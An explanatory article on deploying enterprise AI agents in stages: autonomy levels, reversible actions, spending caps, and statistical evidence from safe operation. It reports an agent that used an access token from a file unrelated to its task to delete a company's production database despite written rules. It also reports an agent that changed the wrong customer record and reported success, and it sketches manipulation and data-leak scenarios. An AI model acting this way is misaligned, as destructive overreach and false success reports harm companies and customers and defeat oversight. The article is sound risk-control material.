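# Phased autonomy and learning levels for enterprise AI: why memory updates are limited first and model training comes later

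## What is staged: the agent's actions and its learning

An enterprise AI agent is a language model connected to a company's business systems, so that it can act in them as well as answer questions. Companies use agents for tasks such as preparing insurance approvals for clinicians, supporting sales staff and sorting incidents in software systems. An agent's mistakes can include wrong payments, altered records and sent emails, and guidance for companies often recommends deploying agents in phases. At first, the agent may take only reversible actions under strict limits, and it learns nothing from its work. The company then lets it learn by keeping notes in a memory. Later still, the company allows tested changes to the agent's standing instructions, its permissions or the underlying model.

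This sequence combines two scales that are easy to confuse. Autonomy covers what the agent may do without a person's approval, and the learning level covers what may change in the agent through experience. A company can change either one without changing the other.

Suppose an online retailer has an agent handle refund requests. About 1,000 arrive each week, or about 143 a day. The agent may pay at most $100 per request and $2,000 per day, and any request that would exceed either cap goes to staff. Software outside the model enforces both caps, so they hold even if a customer's message misleads the model. Twenty refunds of $100 use up the daily allowance. If the agent paid something on every request, the average payment could not exceed $14.

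### The parts of an agent

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a series of actions, with a language model deciding along the way which actions to take, in what order and how many. A conventional refund program follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. The refund agent might look up the order, compare the delivery date with the returns policy, draft a reply and pay, or it might query the carrier first if the parcel never arrived. Whatever a lookup returns becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next action, so a wrong order record early on can lead to a wrong payment.

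Training sets the model's weights, the numerical parameters used in every decision the agent makes. Many companies that deploy agents rent the model and never change its weights. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use. Seventeen relied on closed models, and 14 used off-the-shelf models with no further training. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence among 30 widely used products, nearly all of which run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

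The model runs inside ordinary software that practitioners call the harness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as the software that supplies the control loop, executes the tools and manages turns, so that the model can keep acting without a person stepping in each time. In each pass through the loop, the agent gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome. The harness also gives the model standing instructions on every task. For the refund agent, these would include the returns policy and a list of cases to hand over to staff. In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 79% of deployed agents had instructions that people wrote by hand, sometimes with a language model's help, and about half of the agents had instructions shorter than 500 tokens, which is a few hundred words.

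Tools are functions the model uses to reach other systems. The refund agent needs tools to read orders, send email and make payments. Without the payment tool, the same model could only recommend a refund. Memory is text or records that the harness stores outside the model's weights and keeps for later tasks, such as a note that a certain carrier marks parcels as delivered a day early. Before a task, a retrieval step selects the stored items that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. An agent without memory doesn't change how it handles late parcels as it sees more of them.

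### What the agent may do

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) measure autonomy by how far an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's remaining role. The right-hand column below applies the levels to the retailer.

| Level | User's role | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | A clerk handles each request and calls on the agent for a summary or a draft |
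| L2 | Collaborator | Clerk and agent divide the work, and the clerk can take over at any point |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but seeks the clerk's views along the way |
| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only at an obstacle or for a consequential sign-off |
| L5 | Observer | The agent handles everything; the clerk can read the log and switch the agent off |

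With its caps, the retailer's agent sits at about L4: it pays small refunds alone and passes larger ones to staff.

Giving an agent more tools does not necessarily give it more autonomy. Feng and colleagues define agency as the capacity to act, which depends on tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy, while an agent that has many tools but must check with its user along the way has high agency and low autonomy. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) treat efficacy, the agent's causal effect on its surroundings, as a separate property. They contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars, and note that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and setting. In the retailer's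 case, the $100 cap limits efficacy and the rule that staff decide larger refunds limits autonomy, though people who speak of giving an agent "more autonomy" often mean both.

An agent's permissions are also separate from its capabilities. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a framework they built for ExxonMobil that gives each system two grades. The capability grade runs from C1, a model that returns results when a person calls it, to C5, a system able to run a whole operation. The permission grade runs from A1, where people do the work and call the agent for bounded tasks, to A5, where people only set policy. The capability grade limits how high the permission grade can be. Reviewers then choose a permission grade within that limit, considering how bad an error could be, whether the company could reverse it and who would answer for it.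 If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the system goes back for redesign.

The company applied the grades to two systems already in use. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Reviewers rated its capability C4, but it runs with permission A3, under supervision, because filling in missing data without checks can corrupt downstream systems. The other advises engineers on oil field operations. It has capability C3 and permission A2, so it may only make recommendations, because actions on physical equipment are largely irreversible and a wrong conclusion can endanger people. Zheng and colleagues note that the company can later raise or lower a permission without reassessing the capability. The two cases show how the grading works but not whether it prevented any harm.

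The retailer's agent would probably count as A3 on Zheng's scale, where any action taken without prior approval must be reversible or have some means of limiting the damage. The same agent is at level 4 on Feng's scale, so a level number means little unless the scale is named.

Studies differ on how much autonomy companies grant AI agents. Staufer and colleagues applied Feng's levels to public documentation and found that business agents often run at L3 to L5 once deployed, with an incoming email or a database change starting the work and nobody involved while it runs. In a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Much of the difference probably arises because Staufer and colleagues graded the most capable version a customer could readily configure, whereas Pan and colleagues asked builders about the systems they had running.

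### What may change in the agent

European law treats learning as separate from autonomy. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are non-binding guidance on the EU's AI Act, call autonomy and adaptiveness "different dimensions" of how a system functions. Adaptiveness means self-learning that changes the system's behaviour during use, so the same input may later produce a different result. The Act's definition of AI requires some autonomy but does not require adaptiveness.

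An agent can have wide authority without learning. In a case study by Staufer and colleagues, agents that businesses build with HubSpot's Breeze product can run at L5, starting on their own when data change and working in the background without approval, although the default setting requires it. This doesn't depend on learning. The retailer could fix the model version, the instructions and the tools, keep no memory between tasks, and still let the agent pay every refund without asking for approval. Changing a setting can also be enough to give an agent more authority. According to Anthropic's figures for its coding agent Claude Code, reported by The Decoder, new users automatically approve all actions in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give the agent more freedom.

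The Tab feature in Cursor's code editor, which predicts a programmer's next edit, is the opposite case. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a Cursor post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain from September 2025, describes training the model on which suggestions users accept or reject, using data from over 400 million requests a day. The model learns from live use, but a suggestion enters the code only when the programmer presses the Tab key. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, both acts and learns from live use. Cursor reports that one cycle of retraining, testing and releasing Composer takes about five hours.

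Chase (2026), in *Continual learning for AI agents*, sorts an agent's learning by the part that changes. Learning at the model layer changes the weights through training. Learning at the harness layer changes the harness's code and any instructions and tools that always accompany it; in one method, a coding agent reads the logs of past runs and proposes edits. The context layer holds material outside the harness that configures it, such as extra instructions and skills (reusable guides for particular kinds of task), and Chase notes that people commonly call this layer memory. In Claude Code, for example, the model might be a version of Claude Sonnet, the harness is the Claude Code program, and the context includes an instruction file named CLAUDE.md.

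Chase observes that updates to the model or the harness usually reach every user of an agent, while context can differ by user, team or company. The agent can update its context in the middle of a task, or a separate job can do so afterwards from a batch of logs. Chase writes for LangChain, which sells tools for building and monitoring agents, and his post recommends those tools for this work. LangChain therefore benefits if readers try to improve agents by changing more than the model's weights. His division into model, harness and context still adequately describes where changes can occur.

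It does not line up exactly with the staged sequence, however, because Chase's context layer mixes notes with instructions. The same file can hold a note, such as "This carrier scans parcels early", and a line that works as a standing instruction, such as "Approve every claim against this carrier". In the sequence, a lasting change to such an instruction counts as a policy change, as do changes to tool permissions, the model's weights and the routing rules that determine where each request goes.

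The mathematics doesn't sharply separate memory from policy either. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) write an agent's policy as π_θ(a | o), the probability that the agent takes action a after observation o. Here θ = (ψ, C), where ψ is the model and C is the context, including the prompt and the memory. Any change to C can shift the probabilities, so in this notation a new note in memory can change the policy just as retraining can. The company draws the line between memory and policy for purposes of control.

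### The three stages

In the first stage, the refund agent acts but does not learn. Its weights, instructions and tools stay as they were at release, and it carries nothing over from one request to the next. It takes only actions that the retailer can undo, within the two caps.

The memory stage lets the agent store notes from finished cases and retrieve them in later ones. The model, the instructions and the tools stay the same. Two identical requests a month apart may still get different answers because the notes have changed.

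In the policy stage, the retailer may use what it has learned from the agent's work to change the rules or the model behind every decision. Each change must first pass a gate, a decision point with criteria the retailer set beforehand.

Policy change covers operations with quite different risks. If staff extend the returns window in the instructions from 30 days to 60, anyone can read the edit, and restoring the old file reverses it, but it is uncertain how the model will respond to the new wording. Retraining on last year's refund decisions can alter a vast number of parameters at once. Nobody can work out the new behaviour by reading the parameters, and the effects may extend to tasks outside the training data. Chase names one such effect, catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on new material gets worse at things it could do before. He calls it an open research problem.

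Permissions can also change while the model stays the same. Raising a payment tool's limit from $100 to $500, for example, makes the largest possible single error five times as large. If the agent's own track record prompted the increase, the agent moves on both the autonomy and learning scales, because experience has changed what it may do. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. Under their scheme, a new tool can invalidate the certificate even if the model hasn't been retrained.

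The retailer can set the agent's authority separately from the three learning stages. It could keep the caps at $100 and $2,000 throughout, or raise them while the agent still learns nothing.

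## Reversible actions and strict limits

In the first stage, a company knows little about how often its agent makes mistakes, so it limits the harm those mistakes can do. It sorts the agent's actions by whether it can undo them, decides which ones may run without a person, and caps their size and number.

### Sorting and routing actions

An action is reversible if the company can undo all of its effects within a known time and at a known cost. For example, if the refund agent files a request under the wrong heading, a clerk can move it to the right one in a few seconds. A compensable action has effects that the company can make up for but not undo. The retailer can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, but recovering the money takes staff time and some customers will keep it. An irreversible action has effects that the company can neither undo nor make up for, such as when the agent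 sends one customer's address to another.

By these definitions, a refund is compensable rather than reversible, so an agent limited to reversible actions could never pay anyone. The retailer can let the agent issue refunds by capping them and, where customers can wait, delaying them.

| What the refund agent does | Class | How the retailer routes it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels a request "late parcel" | Reversible | Runs at once |
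| Pays a refund of up to $100 | Compensable | Runs within the caps, after a delay if customers can wait |
| Sends order records to an outside address | Irreversible | Waits for a clerk's approval |

A payment stays reversible while it is delayed, so staff can still cancel a refund that sits in a queue overnight. Approval is harder to apply consistently, because clerks who handle 1,000 requests a week can't read every email before it goes out, even though nobody can recall it afterward. The retailer could let the agent send routine replies from a few fixed templates and require approval only for messages it writes freely.

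The amount of approval work depends on how common irreversible actions are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls (single requests by a model to use a tool) from the company's public API. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, but nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where most changes are easy to revert. The share would probably be much higher for a customer service agent, since the paper gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

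In *Beyond Autonomy*, Pan and Hou (2026) describe a system that automatically routes tasks to different levels of review on a platform for businesses with many branches. Each task gets a risk score, the weighted sum of four signals: the type of operation (0.35), the number of records affected (0.25), whether the task crosses brands or locations (0.25), and how often similar tasks failed in the past 30 days (0.15). Low-scoring tasks that only read data get the lightest review. If a task changes a record, a separate model call reviews the plan before execution, and changes to many records get another check afterward. A task can move up to stricter review partway through, but the agent doing the work can't move it back down.

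About 55% of tasks took the lightest path and 15% the strictest. Pan and Hou report that this routing cut model costs by 58.2% compared with giving every task the full review, with no loss of safety. The figures come from their own platform. None of the four signals measures reversibility directly. An email that discloses one customer's details would presumably count as a change to a single record and score low. A company copying the scheme would therefore still need a separate rule that sends irreversible actions to a person.

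### The PocketOS deletion

How an agent carries out an action may also affect whether a company can undo it. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the coding agent Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking-management software for car-rental firms. Cursor was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account on X. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It responded by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, in nine seconds. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* adds that the agent used an access token from a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token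 to add and remove web domains, and Crane said he did not know it also allowed deletions.

Railway already had a safeguard against accidental deletion, but only in its dashboard. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that people who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Deletion through the API, the interface for other software, took effect immediately and made the backups look unavailable. Crane said that the latest backup he could restore was three months old, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

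Railway recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that API deletions now have the same 48-hour delay. The original deletion still wasn't reversible in the sense used here, because nobody at PocketOS knew when, or whether, the data would come back. In the meantime, its customers had lost three months of reservations.

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. When asked afterwards what had happened, the model listed rules it had broken, which many reports called a confession. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but the deletion itself shows that the written rules didn't prevent it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* explains that, in general, instructions make a forbidden action less likely but contain no mechanism that blocks it. A token without permission to delete volumes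 would have blocked the deletion whatever text the model produced.

### Caps and the largest possible loss

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends constraints that agents cannot override. The agencies would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and widen access in phases. They also warn against checking permissions only at start-up. In one hypothetical scenario, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to a support system. The system keeps relying on old authorisations, and the attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The retailer's payment software should therefore check both caps on every payment.

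If it does, the retailer can work out the most it could lose through wrong refunds. Let C be the daily cap and D the number of days until staff detect a fault and stop the agent. The loss L then satisfies

L ≤ C × D.

With a cap of $2,000 and three days to detection, L is at most $6,000.

Estimating the expected loss would require knowing how often the agent fails. Suppose it wrongly pays $100 on a fraction p of its 143 daily requests. Without a daily cap, the expected loss over three days is 143 × p × $100 × 3, or $42,900p. This is $429 if the failure rate is 1% and $4,290 if it is 10%. A retailer that has only just installed the agent may have no good grounds for choosing between those rates. The $6,000 bound holds for both, and would hold even if the agent got every request wrong.

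The bound also covers errors that aren't independent. A customer might discover a phrase that makes the agent pay, then share it online, and hundreds of people might use it that afternoon. Last month's failure rate would be of little use for predicting that afternoon's errors, but the payment software would still stop at $2,000.

The retailer still has to know how quickly it would notice a fault. If staff compare refunds with orders only once a month, a fault may go unnoticed for 30 days, which raises the bound to $60,000. The bound also depends on how the cap defines a day. If the cap applies to any 24-hour period, a 72-hour fault can cost at most $6,000. If it resets at midnight, a 72-hour fault that begins at noon touches four calendar days and could cost $8,000.

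Delaying payments lowers the maximum loss. If each refund waits one day and staff cancel everything in the queue when they find the fault, only two days' payments will have left by then, so the retailer can lose at most $4,000. The drawback is that customers who are owed refunds also wait an extra day.

The calculation covers only money paid out through the payment tool. An agent that refuses valid refunds can drive customers away, and a spending cap doesn't limit that loss.

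### When a trial is worth its cost

Caps leave staff to handle whatever exceeds them, and the company waits longer for the agent's full benefit. The economic theory of irreversible decisions under uncertainty, which Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, developed in 1974 papers, explains why a company might accept these drawbacks. If better information is coming, a company that makes an irreversible choice now gives up the chance to act on it. Keeping the choice open therefore has value, which economists call option value.

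Suppose the retailer would gain $100,000 from full deployment if the agent is reliable and lose $300,000 if it isn't. A trial costs $20,000 and shows whether the agent is reliable. If it is, the retailer deploys it fully. Otherwise, the retailer stops.

If the agent has a 70% chance of being reliable, deploying it immediately has an expected value of 0.7 × $100,000 − 0.3 × $300,000, or minus $20,000. Running the trial first has an expected value of 0.7 × $100,000 − $20,000, or $50,000. The retailer pays for the trial whether or not the agent is reliable, but avoids the $300,000 loss if it isn't.

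At 95%, immediate deployment is worth $80,000 and the trial $75,000. The trial is worth less because the retailer would pay $20,000 to avoid an expected loss of $15,000.

The trial beats immediate deployment when the chance that the agent is unreliable, multiplied by $300,000, exceeds $20,000, which happens when the probability of reliability is below about 93%. Below 20%, the trial isn't worth its cost either, and the retailer should do neither. Unlike the loss bound, this argument needs a probability, but a rough estimate is often enough. A manager who can say only that the agent is "probably reliable, perhaps 60% to 90%" should run the trial, because it is the best choice throughout that range.

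The result depends heavily on how much of the damage the retailer could undo. If it could reverse most of the harm and a failed deployment lost only $30,000, deploying at once would be worth $61,000 at the 70% probability, compared with $50,000 for the trial. This is a reason to let reversible actions run immediately and save trials for irreversible ones.

The example assumes the trial is fully informative, but a real trial covers a limited number of cases and can mislead. The $20,000 must also include any benefit the retailer forgoes while it waits and any damage the agent does in the meantime. Caps help because the retailer can use them to limit the total loss from wrong refunds during the trial.

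### An experiment with typed action contracts

Few published experiments compare the same business agent with and without such limits. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) does so in an application for managing customer records. The model can only propose actions, and each proposal passes through a typed action contract that specifies the action's required inputs, who may use it, and how the application checks and executes it. If a request could refer to several customers, the system is supposed to ask which one the user means. Tasks with several steps wait for the user's confirmation.

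Sohail and Haider wrote 25 scenarios, many of them designed to provoke errors, and ran each one with all the protections on and again without the input check, the confirmation step or the filter that hides forbidden actions from the model. The application's own back-end checks stayed on throughout. They used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and relatively weak model, to see whether the protections would work without a more capable one.

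With the protections, the system completed 23 of 25 tasks and made no unsafe changes. Without them, it completed 17 and made two unsafe changes, both to the wrong customer's record. In one scenario, a user asked to update John's phone number when there were three Johns on file. The unprotected system changed the wrong John's record and reported success. The back end accepted the change because the user had permission to make it and the data had the right form. The retailer's caps wouldn't catch this kind of error either, since a $90 refund to the wrong John is within both limits.

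More surprisingly, the unprotected system also completed fewer tasks. Seven of its eight incomplete tasks involved an ambiguous name or several steps. The quality of the error messages may partly explain the difference. When asked to create a customer record from only a name, the protected system reported which fields were missing, and the model asked the user for them. The unprotected system returned a general failure message, and the model guessed at values until its third attempt succeeded. However, people had to step in on eight of the 25 tasks with the protections, and on none without them.

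In this small study, Sohail and Haider ran each scenario once per condition, with one model and one application, and they were testing their own system. If the protections made no difference to completion, a gap at least as large as 23 to 17 would turn up in about 7% of such experiments (by Fisher's exact test). The difference in unsafe changes, two against none, is even weaker evidence. Sohail and Haider also turned off all three protections together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

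The paper argues that some of the protections don't need statistical evidence because code enforces them. That seems right for permissions: if the software never offers the model a delete action, the action stays unavailable however many trials are run. The argument doesn't apply to the check for ambiguous names, which worked in three of four cases.

### Where the limits fail

A cap on money does not stop the agent from disclosing private information. One email can contain the addresses of 5,000 customers, and the disclosure cannot be undone once the recipient has read it. The retailer could reduce this risk by letting the agent open only the order that a request concerns.

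Rules that judge each action separately can also miss harm from a sequence of actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an external email. The agent may have permission for both steps, and each may be harmless alone, but together they can leak confidential data. The paper proposes checking each new action against everything the agent has already done on the task. It offers this as a conceptual framework and reports no experiment.

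Reversible steps can add up to an irreversible result in the same way. Suppose the retailer also lets its agent correct delivery addresses and order replacement goods. Staff can change an address back and can cancel a replacement until the warehouse ships it. But if the agent enters a fraudster's address and then orders a replacement, the parcel may ship before anyone checks. Anthropic's 0.8% figure can't account for such cases, because its researchers had to classify each tool call in isolation.

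A company that relies on undo needs to be able to reverse an action for longer than it takes to notice a mistake. Railway's 48-hour delay would have been long enough for PocketOS, where Crane noticed the deletion and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But if the retailer took three days to find a fault, it could no longer undo the first day's errors.

Users may also stop approving each action as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, new users fully auto-approved 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for problems. That may work well for code, which people can test before release. It's a poor substitute for approving irreversible actions, because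 the agent may have already sent an email, for example, before anyone interrupts.

Finally, a cap on each agent doesn't limit the group's total. If the retailer opens ten national websites and gives each one an agent with a $2,000 daily cap, the combined limit over three days rises from $6,000 to $60,000. Ten unrelated faults in the same week would be unlikely, but the agents probably share a model and instructions, so a message that fools one may well fool the rest. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note that some agents can also create further agents to handle parts of a task. If each new agent received its own cap, the total could grow without anyone raising a cap. The retailer can prevent this by capping the account that all the agents pay from.

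That solution works because money is easy to add up. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes a harder case, in which a bank must keep its advisers' confidential deal information away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. The reply may contain information related to the deal, even though each agent has stayed within its permissions. To catch this, the bank needs a check with access to a record of both agents' actions.

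## What a record of safe operation can prove

Caps limit the retailer's losses even if the retailer doesn't know how often its agent fails. To raise the caps sensibly, it needs an estimate of the failure rate, the probability that the agent makes a harmful error on one task. It can get this estimate from the first stage, because every request the agent handles under the caps is also a test. The retailer has to decide in advance what counts as a failure, such as a refund that the returns policy doesn't allow, and then check the agent's work against the order records.

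### From clean tasks to a failure rate

Suppose the agent handles 300 requests and staff find no failures. An agent that fails once in 100 requests would have only about a 5% chance of a record this clean, so the record is good evidence that the failure rate is lower than that. It doesn't show that the rate is zero, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 requests would have about a 74% chance of handling 300 without a failure.

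If the agent fails with probability p on each task, and its failures are independent, the chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A common convention is to reject any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that survives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. By this rule, 300 clean refunds support a failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%.

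If the record includes failures, the bound is the rate at which the agent would do this well or better only 5% of the time. For two failures in n tasks, the retailer adds up the chances of zero, one and two failures and solves

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) + ½n(n − 1)p²(1 − p)^(n−2) = 0.05.

With n = 3,000, the bound is about 0.21%, roughly double that for a clean record. To get back to 0.1%, the agent would need to reach about 6,300 tasks in total without another failure.

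| Tasks | Failures | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Time at 1,000 requests a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | About 2 days |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% | 3 weeks |
| 3,000 | 2 | 0.21% | 3 weeks |
| 6,300 | 2 | 0.10% | Just over 6 weeks |

The retailer can use the bound to decide whether to raise a cap. At a failure rate of 0.1%, an agent that handles 1,000 requests a week makes about one mistake a week. That mistake costs at most $100 under the present cap, or $500 if the retailer raises the cap to $500. At 1%, the same change could raise the expected weekly loss from $1,000 to $5,000, if the daily cap allowed it.

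*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that classical confidence describes how severe the test was. Here, 95% confidence means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this agent is better than the bound. To calculate that probability, the retailer would also have to say how likely it thought each failure rate was before the trial began.

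### How far a clean record stretches

A company that has run a system safely on a small scale usually wants to know how much more it can run before the risk becomes too high. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, give a mathematical answer, using self-driving vehicles as their example. In what they call confidence bootstrapping, a little confidence in the system's safety justifies a little operation, and if that operation goes well, the added confidence justifies more. At each point, the operator has a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation over which the chance of any mishap stays below a chosen limit.

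In their model, each trip has the same unknown probability q of a mishap, and mishaps are independent. Before operation starts, an assessor gives a probability P that the system has no dangerous design fault, so that q = 0. With probability 1 − P there is a fault, and q has some positive value. If the system then completes T trips without a mishap, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it will complete another kT:

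R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + kT)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T].

The assessor can't use this formula without knowing how likely each value of q is for a faulty system. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem by having the assessor state only the part of the prior belief that the evidence justifies, which here is P, and then using the distribution of q that makes R smallest. The worst case is a fault of intermediate frequency, because a frequent fault would probably have shown itself already and a very rare one probably won't appear in the next period either.

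Suppose P is 92% and the operator has run T trips without a mishap and wants to run 5T more. In the worst case, a fault, if there is one, had a 69% chance of causing no mishap in the first T trips and has an 84% chance of causing one in the next 5T. The clean record raises the probability that there is no fault from 92% to about 94.3%. Multiplying the remaining 5.7% chance of a fault by 84% gives a 4.8% chance of a mishap, so the operator can be just over 95% confident of having none.

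The horizon measures an amount of operation, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. In an example by Bishop and colleagues, a company runs five industrial vehicles for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months, without a mishap. With k = 5, its horizon is 600 vehicle-months, which would last ten years if the fleet stayed the same size. If the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to about ten months before lengthening again. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon drops no lower than 15.4 months.

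The retailer would face the same problem if it expanded from one website to ten. It took three weeks to collect its first 3,000 requests, but ten sites would receive that many in about two days. If it still held a review every three weeks, 30,000 requests would arrive between reviews rather than 3,000.

The result of this method depends heavily on the prior belief, P. To be 95% confident about a future period as long as the past one, the assessor needs P to be 82%. For a period 100 times as long, P has to be about 95% already, so the operating record adds almost nothing.

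The result also depends on conditions that can be hard to meet. The system and the way people use it must stay the same, past trips must be a fair sample of future ones, and there must have been no mishaps. The calculation relies on the possibility that q is zero, which a single mishap would rule out. Bishop and colleagues think a substantial probability of q = 0 is plausible for very simple systems, such as a monitor that brakes for a fixed obstacle, but not generally for complex systems built on machine learning. For complex systems, they suggest using a very low failure rate instead of zero, which works for short periods but needs further evidence later.

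The retailer might reasonably be 92% sure that the short piece of code enforcing its caps has no faults, but it can't believe the same of the agent, which will make some mistakes. The 3/n rule and its extension for observed failures therefore suit the agent better, while confidence bootstrapping is more useful for the software that limits it.

### Rare and severe harms

A lower acceptable failure rate requires a longer record of safe operation. If the retailer would tolerate no more than one disclosure of customer records per million requests, it would need about three million requests without a disclosure. At 1,000 requests a week, that would take almost 58 years.

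Makers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study calculated that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The 3/n rule gives the same result, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles.

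Zhao and colleagues show how a strong prior belief can reduce the distance required. They suppose that engineers are already 90% confident that the vehicle is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because simple safety systems back up its main software. Conservative Bayesian inference then requires 69 million miles without a fatality to reach 95% confidence, which means raising the odds that the vehicle is safe from 9:1 to 19:1. A clean record roughly doubles the odds because a very safe vehicle would almost always drive that far without a fatality, while one only slightly worse than human drivers would do so about 47% of the time.

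If the engineers start with only 10% confidence, the same method requires 476 million miles, far more than the classical calculation does. Prior confidence can save a lot of testing, but only if the engineers have good reasons for it. A 90% belief in near-perfect behaviour would be hard to justify for an agent running on a rented model whose training the retailer can't inspect.

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue that developers will have to deploy without this level of proof, because the only practical way to collect enough evidence is to operate at scale, which is what the evidence is supposed to justify. They propose deploying when the available evidence supports an expectation of acceptable safety, even if considerable uncertainty remains. The developer must also have tested as far as practical and followed rigorous engineering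 practice. It must have a strong safety culture and use feedback from operation to find and correct problems quickly.

Much of this feedback would come from near misses. If these are much more common than accidents, a developer can learn from them before many accidents happen. At the retailer, a near miss might occur when staff cancel a refund in the overnight queue, or when the email software blocks an attempt to send order records to an unknown address. Ten blocked attempts in a month would be a clear warning even if no customer's data had leaked.

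The argument is persuasive where mistakes do little harm or caps already limit the loss. It's weaker for severe harms that arrive without warning. Koopman and Wagner note that some dangerous situations are each so rare that even 100 million miles of data will miss many of them, although together they may be common enough to matter. Quick feedback can help prevent similar accidents later, but it may come too late to prevent the first. Koopman and Wagner also warn developers not to accept a low initial standard on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs.

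### Why an agent's record can mislead

The 3/n rule assumes that the retailer has observed n independent tasks, noticed every failure and sampled the same kind of work that the agent will do next. Each of these assumptions can easily fail for a business agent.

The first problem is that errors may not be independent. Suppose the 3,000 requests came from 100 delivery incidents, each affecting 30 customers, and the agent treats everyone in an incident alike. The retailer has then seen only 100 independent cases, so the bound on the share of incidents the agent gets wrong is about 3%, not 0.1%. One new incident could also produce 30 wrong refunds. Bishop and colleagues consider independence a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare, but that is less reassuring for agents that share a model and respond to similar messages.

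Some failures also go unnoticed. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund will probably complain, but one who receives money by mistake may not. If staff find only half of the failures, a clean record of 3,000 tasks supports an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate. If they find one in ten, the bound is 1%. The retailer could estimate the share it misses by having a second person check a random sample of requests in detail.

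Even when staff notice a failure, the log may record too little about it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) models a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. After one failure, an assessor who knew only that something had gone wrong could regain 95% confidence through enough further failure-free operation. Under one set of prior beliefs, an assessor who knew which kind of failure it was could never regain it. This result is extreme because the method assumes the worst that those beliefs allow, here that a good monitor would never fail in that way. But it shows how a less detailed log can make a system look safer. The retailer should therefore record wrong payments, wrong refusals and disclosures separately.

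The first stage also likely contains easier work. Koopman and Wagner warn about road tests that cover only "easy" miles, and a $100 cap similarly sends expensive and often more complicated refunds to staff. Suppose only 30 of the 3,000 requests involved a disputed delivery. A clean record on those 30 supports a failure rate below about 9.5% for disputes. If disputes made up a fifth of requests after the retailer raised the cap, they alone could cause failures on up to 1.9% of all requests. The retailer needs a separate count for each kind of request that will become more common.

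Human approval can hide the agent's failure rate. If an agent fails on 1% of tasks and clerks catch nine out of ten mistakes before payment, only 0.1% of the recorded refunds will be wrong. That rate is accurate for the agent and clerks together, but it would be ten times higher without the clerks. To measure the agent alone, the retailer should save each proposed action before a clerk changes it and count the bad proposals as failures. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly recommends that test reports include prohibited actions that an agent attempted and the system blocked.

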